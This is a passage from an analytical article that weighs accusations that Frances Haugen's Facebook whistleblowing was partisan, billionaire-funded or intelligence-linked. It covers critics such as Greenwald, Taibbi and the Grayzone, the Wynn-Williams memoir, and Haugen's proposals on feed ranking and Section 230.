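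Tye's career also does not fit the idea of a party loyalist well. The surveillance complaint that led him to found Whistleblower Aid was about practices of the Obama administration, which employed him at the time. This does not make him neutral about Trump, but it suggests that his interest in whistleblowing began with something other than helping Democrats. Lawyers who specialize in a small field also often appear in several of its best-known cases.

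### Sympathy and direction

Haugen denied any partisan motive. She told the Journal that the problems in the documents crossed party lines and that she had met lawmakers from both parties. Smith looked for a hidden sponsor and wrote that he had found nothing to suggest "more, or less, than meets the eye". His judgment deserves some weight because he had access to the consortium's internal messages and to several of the people involved. But his newspaper belonged to the consortium, and the people who vouched for Haugen to him were Horwitz, the reporter she worked with, and Lessig, her lawyer.

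Republicans' behavior is better evidence against the charge of partisanship, since they had no reason to help a Democratic project. Senator Mike Lee of Utah, the senior Republican on the antitrust subcommittee, said "the documents speak for themselves" and was preparing legislation on competition and child safety. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram's effects on children. Bozell told the Journal that Facebook's "biggest fear" was conservatives and liberals uniting to break up its apps.

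Conservatives disagreed about the campaign against Facebook. A writer in National Review (2021) called the populist right's wish to destroy Facebook "asinine" and said government could not repair the culture. Another National Review contributor thought Haugen's campaign was a liberal psychological operation meant to make Facebook censor more conservatives. But Haugen's evidence was just as useful to Republicans as to Democrats, which makes her an odd choice for a partisan Democratic campaign. Republican interest in her evidence does not prove that she was impartial, because many Republicans had their own quarrel with Facebook over speech.

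If a party had directed the release, it would probably have left some evidence, such as instructions about which files to copy or payments from a party committee. The articles in the Daily Wire, the Free Beacon and the Federalist contain no such evidence. They establish that Haugen gave money to Democrats and that people with Democratic backgrounds handled her publicity. Her advisers' backgrounds are a good reason to read her policy proposals with some care, but they don't come close to establishing the "initiative" that the Free Beacon described.

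### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the return of the charge

The charge resurfaced in 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company's leaders. The Washington Free Beacon's *Top Dem Operative Bill Burton Behind PR Campaign for Facebook Whistleblower* reported that Bryson Gillette had sent a press release for the book on March 5 from an email domain apparently created for her. The Free Beacon took this as a sign that she was "part of a similar push" to Haugen's. Bryson Gillette did not reply to the Free Beacon's questions.

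The article also reported that the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House, paid Burton's firm, Bryson Gillette, more than $350,000 in 2024. His business therefore depends partly on the party. But the payments came three years after his work for Haugen, and they do not show who paid him to promote either whistleblower.

The Free Beacon's link between Wynn-Williams and Omidyar is weak. She had worked for the foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, which is a partner of the nonprofit Reset Tech, as is Omidyar's Luminate. A more ordinary explanation is that she had a book about Facebook and hired a firm that had handled the best-known Facebook whistleblower. The Free Beacon did not know when the relationship began or how far it went.

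Wynn-Williams, who left Facebook in 2017, relied heavily on her own recollections, some of which former colleagues disputed, whereas Haugen's case rests mainly on documents that other people wrote. Meta, as Facebook was by then called, used a familiar argument against Wynn-Williams, saying that she had lost her job for "poor performance and toxic behavior" and calling her "a disgruntled activist trying to sell books", according to Levy, in *Meta Tries to Bury a Tell-All Book*. Even so, a Republican senator, Josh Hawley of Missouri, invited her to testify.

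Republicans have remained interested in Meta's critics. In 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican co-chairman of the Senate's Whistleblower Protection Caucus, wrote to the company about allegations that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers, and asked for answers by August 5. Hinchliffe reported that Meta reached an $18 billion settlement that same month over harm to children's mental health.

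Meta has said less about *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's film about Haugen, which opened on October 9, 2026. It declined to comment for NPR's *Aaron Sorkin warns of Facebook's recklessness in 'The Social Reckoning'* (2026), which describes the film as biographical fiction. Meta may have seen little to gain from disputing the film. According to The Washington Times (2026), it cost around $30 million to produce, took in about $8.4 million worldwide in its opening weekend, and received mixed to negative reviews.

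Sony Pictures' *The Social Reckoning* could still affect how audiences judge the partisan charge. The film's website lists Roger McNamee, an early Facebook investor who became a critic of the company, as an executive producer, and he is also a character in the story. Sorkin builds toward the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, a divisive event in American party politics. Haugen told Cadwalladr that the filmmakers chose to link the riot to her disclosures, and that she came forward about nine months after it. She has said since 2021 that her main concern was the danger Facebook posed in poorer countries, a subject that gave Democrats and Republicans much less to fight about.

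## Why did Greenwald, Taibbi and the Grayzone distrust the campaign, and how strong is their case?

Some of Haugen's harshest critics had long defended people who leaked secrets. In 2013, Glenn Greenwald had reported on Edward Snowden's disclosures about National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance. Matt Taibbi had become known for attacking Wall Street banks in Rolling Stone. The Grayzone is a left-wing website opposed to American foreign policy. Like the conservatives, they thought Haugen's campaign would lead to more censorship, but they put more of the blame on billionaires, large news organizations and intelligence agencies.

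By 2021 people disagreed about whether Greenwald and Taibbi still belonged to the left. InfluenceWatch calls Greenwald "left-leaning" in the same sentence that reports his concern about the censorship of conservatives. Greenwald wrote that liberal outlets had tried to expel him from "Decent Liberal Society" because he rejected the theory that Russia controlled Donald Trump, which Taibbi had also mocked. Shellenberger, Gutentag and Taibbi (2023) attacked what they called the "Censorship Industrial Complex" in an article that became part of a House hearing record.

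### Greenwald's argument about funders

Greenwald published his article on the day Haugen testified in London. He wrote that Pierre Omidyar and his foundation also fund "many if not most" of the groups that try to control political speech online in the name of fighting disinformation and extremism. He argued that a billionaire's views will inevitably come to dominate any project of which he is the "exclusive or primary funder", even if he never gives an order. Greenwald concluded that the Haugen campaign was the latest attempt by a few like-minded rich people to decide what everyone else may say on the internet.

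Greenwald's evidence came from The Intercept, the news site he co-founded in 2013 with Omidyar's money. The founders demanded that Omidyar stay out of editorial decisions, and Greenwald says Omidyar kept his word. Greenwald was the site's highest-paid journalist while he attacked groups that Omidyar funded. When reporters elsewhere planned stories about the split, Omidyar told Greenwald he had expected such disagreements from the start.

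Even so, Greenwald says, the site drifted toward Omidyar's opinions. It sold no subscriptions or advertising, and its senior editors earned more than they could elsewhere, so they had only Omidyar to please. They hired reporters who shared his hostility to Trump. Greenwald thought their wish to please Omidyar was often "more subliminal than conscious". Greenwald resigned in 2020 after a dispute with the editors over an article about Joe Biden.

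The mechanism is plausible, because people who depend on one donor have a reason to guess what he wants. But many journalists whom Omidyar did not pay were also hostile to Trump in those years, and the editors might have shifted the same way without Omidyar. Greenwald had also quarreled with the editors whose motives he was describing, and his own years at the site count against calling this influence "inevitable".

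The argument does not fit Whistleblower Aid well, because Omidyar's known grants were far too small a share of its revenue to show that he was its exclusive or primary funder. It fits Luminate's work for Haugen in Europe better, because Luminate is one of Omidyar's own organizations. That work came too late to affect what she disclosed, but it could have affected how she promoted her case.

Greenwald's case is stronger when he applies it to the whole field. He wrote that a handful of billionaires pays for almost all of the campaign to police the internet. If so, they could influence which whistleblowers get help and which reforms get attention, even if no single group depends on one of them. He gave no figures, and testing the claim would require adding up grants across dozens of organizations.

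Greenwald also wrongly described Whistleblower Aid as "bizarrely led by" Mark Zaid. Its chief executive was Libby Liu, and Just Security's *Mark Zaid* gives Zaid's title as "Founding Legal Partner". Zaid told Gizmodo that he handled federal cases, especially those about national security. The error matters because Greenwald used Zaid's hostility to Snowden and WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange to discredit the whole organization.

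### Taibbi's charge of stage management

Taibbi (2021) wrote in *The Awesome Hypocrisy of the "Facebook Papers" Moral Panic* that he had seldom seen "as openly stage-managed a crisis". In his account, Haugen gave The Wall Street Journal her best material for a month-long "news blitz", then kept the outrage going by handing "scraps" to the consortium.

Most of Taibbi's account is accurate, and the word "openly" sets it apart from theories about a hidden sponsor. He leaves out that Haugen wanted to reach journalists outside the English-speaking world.

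Taibbi was at least as annoyed with the press. In his subtitle, he accuses the consortium's members of pretending to be outraged at a platform "that does exactly what their companies do, only better". News companies profit from outrage and compete with Facebook for advertising, so they had reasons to enjoy its troubles. But neither hypocrisy nor self-interest shows that their reporters misquoted the documents.

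### The alleged ties to US intelligence

The Grayzone made the most dramatic accusation. In *Facebook 'whistleblower' Frances Haugen represented by US intelligence* (2021), Alexander Rubinstein wrote that "former intelligence insiders" led Whistleblower Aid, and that Haugen seemed to be "little more than a tool" in a plan to give the national security state more control over Facebook. The libertarian Ron Paul Institute reprinted the article in full.

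The Grayzone has a disputed reputation. The Free Press' *Fifty Shades of The Grayzone* accuses it of flattering authoritarian governments and cites a Washington Post report that one of its editors had done paid work for Iranian state television. Max Blumenthal, the site's founder, replied in *Washington Post Defames The Grayzone* (2024) that the editor had done the work openly and before he joined the staff. Readers can check the careers Rubinstein described without settling that dispute.

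Andrew Bakaj, one of Haugen's lawyers, is a former CIA officer. He is the only one of the four Whistleblower Aid figures in the article who is shown to have worked for an intelligence agency. Zaid told Gizmodo that Bakaj had himself been a whistleblower at the CIA, and that an inspector general had found that an official illegally retaliated against him. That history suggests that Bakaj fell out with the agency at least as much as it suggests that he still serves it.

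Liu spent more than 14 years as president of Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, and then ran the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship. Congress set up Radio Free Asia in the 1990s. Rubinstein called it "CIA-founded", but the station the CIA backed was an earlier one of the same name, in the 1950s. Liu's career suggests that she supports American policy toward China, but it does not show that anyone in government told her what to do about Facebook.

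Rubinstein's account of Tye goes further beyond the evidence. He wrote that Tye, then at the State Department, worked with the NSA "on tactics to undermine the leaker", meaning Snowden. His source appears to be Tye's remark that he got an NSA briefing because the department had to respond to Snowden's leaks. That response could have involved many things, such as answering questions from foreign governments. Tye later filed a complaint about the surveillance he learned about in the briefing.

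Haugen did work with Facebook's counterespionage team. Rubinstein took her comments on Iran, China, Myanmar and Ethiopia as a sign that her testimony followed a State Department agenda. The transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023) supports a more ordinary explanation. She discussed China and Iran after a senator asked about them, and she complained that Facebook's safety systems covered only two of Ethiopia's six languages.

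The article contains no evidence of contact between an intelligence agency and anyone working on Haugen's case. The idea that Whistleblower Aid "cultivated" her also doesn't fit the order of events, since she had been talking to a Journal reporter for months before she called Tye.

### John Kiriakou and the Sterling case

Rubinstein's main source against Zaid was John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who went to prison after speaking out about the agency's use of torture. Kiriakou told him that Zaid had betrayed clients. He also said it was "my own personal belief" that Zaid was the intelligence agencies' preferred whistleblower lawyer.

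Kiriakou had been attacking Zaid for some time. Intel Today's *Spy Quotes* (2020) quotes him on the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. He said Zaid's involvement "leads me to believe" that the whistleblower was either an idiot or acting on instructions. In a later column, Kiriakou (2022) admitted his bias and called Zaid "a scoundrel". He also wrote there that the CIA had taught him to offer proof rather than hide behind phrases like "leads me to believe", a standard his own comments on Zaid do not meet.

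Some evidence for the charge of betrayal comes from the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer and client of Zaid's whom a jury convicted in 2015 of leaking classified information. The journalist Marcy Wheeler, who covered the trial, collected the testimony in emptywheel's *The Mark Zaid Materials from the Jeffrey Sterling Trial*. An FBI agent testified that the CIA had told her about a contact from Zaid and his law partner in February 2003. According to the CIA, the lawyers said an unnamed client was worried about a nuclear operation and had threatened to go to the media. The agent later learned that the client was Sterling. The judge allowed this testimony to explain the course of her investigation, not as proof of what the lawyers had said.

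Zaid answered in September 2017, in a statement that Intel Today's *Jeffrey Sterling* (2017) reproduces. He denied ever telling the government that Sterling was going to reveal classified information, and said that neither Sterling nor his defense lawyers had ever reported him to the bar. He also disputed the agent's description of the 2003 conversation but, as one of Wheeler's readers pointed out, did not say clearly whether he or his partner had contacted the CIA about a client. Sterling declined to comment to the Grayzone.

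The accusation is therefore unproved, but Zaid's answer does not fully address it. The remaining doubt could reasonably worry an intelligence officer looking for a lawyer. It matters much less for Haugen, who had a company's documents and relied mainly on Tye. Zaid does not appear to have responded to the Grayzone's article itself.

### The comparison with Snowden, Manning and Assange

These critics were also struck by how well Haugen was treated. Snowden lives in exile in Moscow. Chelsea Manning, who leaked files on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, spent more than six years in prison. Assange, who published those files, was in a London prison in 2021, fighting extradition to the United States. Senators from both parties thanked Haugen, and Twitter immediately verified her new account. Rubinstein noted that Twitter had never verified Assange's. *Haugen isn't really a 'Facebook whistleblower'*,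 by the British journalist Jonathan Cook (2021), also began with the establishment's enthusiasm for her.

The law explains much of the difference. Snowden and Manning disclosed classified government information, which can bring charges under the Espionage Act, while Haugen disclosed a company's records and filed complaints with the SEC. The Markup's editor, Julia Angwin, suggested that this careful route might be why Facebook had not taken legal action.

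Haugen's warm reception in the Senate is better evidence of how senators saw Facebook than of whether she was an authentic whistleblower. Senators who already distrusted the company had reason to welcome her, and no government secrets were at stake. Her authenticity depends on whether the documents were real and whether she had the access she claimed. Facebook disputed her choice of documents and her conclusions, but it did not call the documents forgeries.

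Whistleblower Aid itself drew the same contrast. On its website, which Rubinstein quotes, the group said that it "is not Wikileaks" and would never help clients leak classified information. Zaid told Gizmodo that the group's contact system accepts only text, so that nobody can send it documents. Both Zaid and Bakaj had publicly supported Assange's prosecution, and Zaid opposed a pardon for Snowden.

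Their hostility is real, but the rule is ordinary for a law office, since lawyers who helped clients leak classified files could be prosecuted themselves. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2010) observed that some advocates of open government and whistleblower protection were also wary of WikiLeaks, so distrust of the site was not limited to people close to the government.

The critics have a stronger case when they question what lawful disclosure achieves. When Tye complained about NSA surveillance in 2014, he let the government review his newspaper article before publication. According to Rubinstein, neither the NSA nor the State Department changed its policy, and President Obama later allowed the NSA to share the data more widely. Tye said he would never have learned enough to complain without Snowden's leaks. Lawful disclosure can therefore protect a whistleblower without fixing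 the problem, and it may depend on someone else having broken the rules.

Haugen told the Senate Commerce Committee that more tech employees should come forward through "legitimate channels". She used official channels herself, but much of her influence came from giving documents to a newspaper.

### The censorship charge

Rubinstein suggested that Haugen might have been "colluding" with Facebook, because she was going to meet its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions. In her written testimony, Haugen had called that board "as blind as the public". McCarthy found no evidence for the similar claim that Facebook had planted her, and rated it "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's lowest rating. Facebook's denial proves little by itself, but the reports that it considered suing her and privately tried to discredit her make a staged leak very unlikely.

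The more reasonable fear was that her proposals would restrict speech even if she was sincere. Rubinstein said she wanted more content moderation, but her main proposals to the Senate were about how Facebook's software ranks and spreads posts, whatever opinions they express. She wanted chronological feeds, with some demotion of spam, and a rule that users must open a link before they share it. She also wanted Congress to change Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, so that companies would be liable for their ranking decisions. She told Senator Ted Cruz that this was not "picking winners and losers in the marketplace of ideas". She also said that Facebook's plan to rely on artificial intelligence to find harmful posts was "doomed to fail".

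Luminate, which also wanted design rules, said the answer was "not the regulation of one kind of speech or another". That statement is a good reply to the claim that Haugen and her backers openly asked for censorship of particular opinions.

Design rules also affect what people see, so the worry remains. Haugen told the Senate Commerce Committee that shared posts make up 35 percent of what people see in some countries, so making sharing harder could noticeably reduce the reach of activists and small publishers who depend on sharing. If companies could be sued over their rankings, they might demote lawful but controversial posts to be safe. Someone also has to decide what counts as spam. Luminate wanted to reduce the incentives to amplify "harmful content", which someone would have to define too.

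Haugen was also reluctant to leave the choice to users. She told Senator Rick Scott that if Facebook let people choose between a chronological feed and one ranked by engagement, they might pick the more addictive one. The bill that British lawmakers were considering when she testified in London went beyond design and covered some legal content that could harm adults, so her evidence could help pass a law that regulated content directly, even though she preferred other methods.
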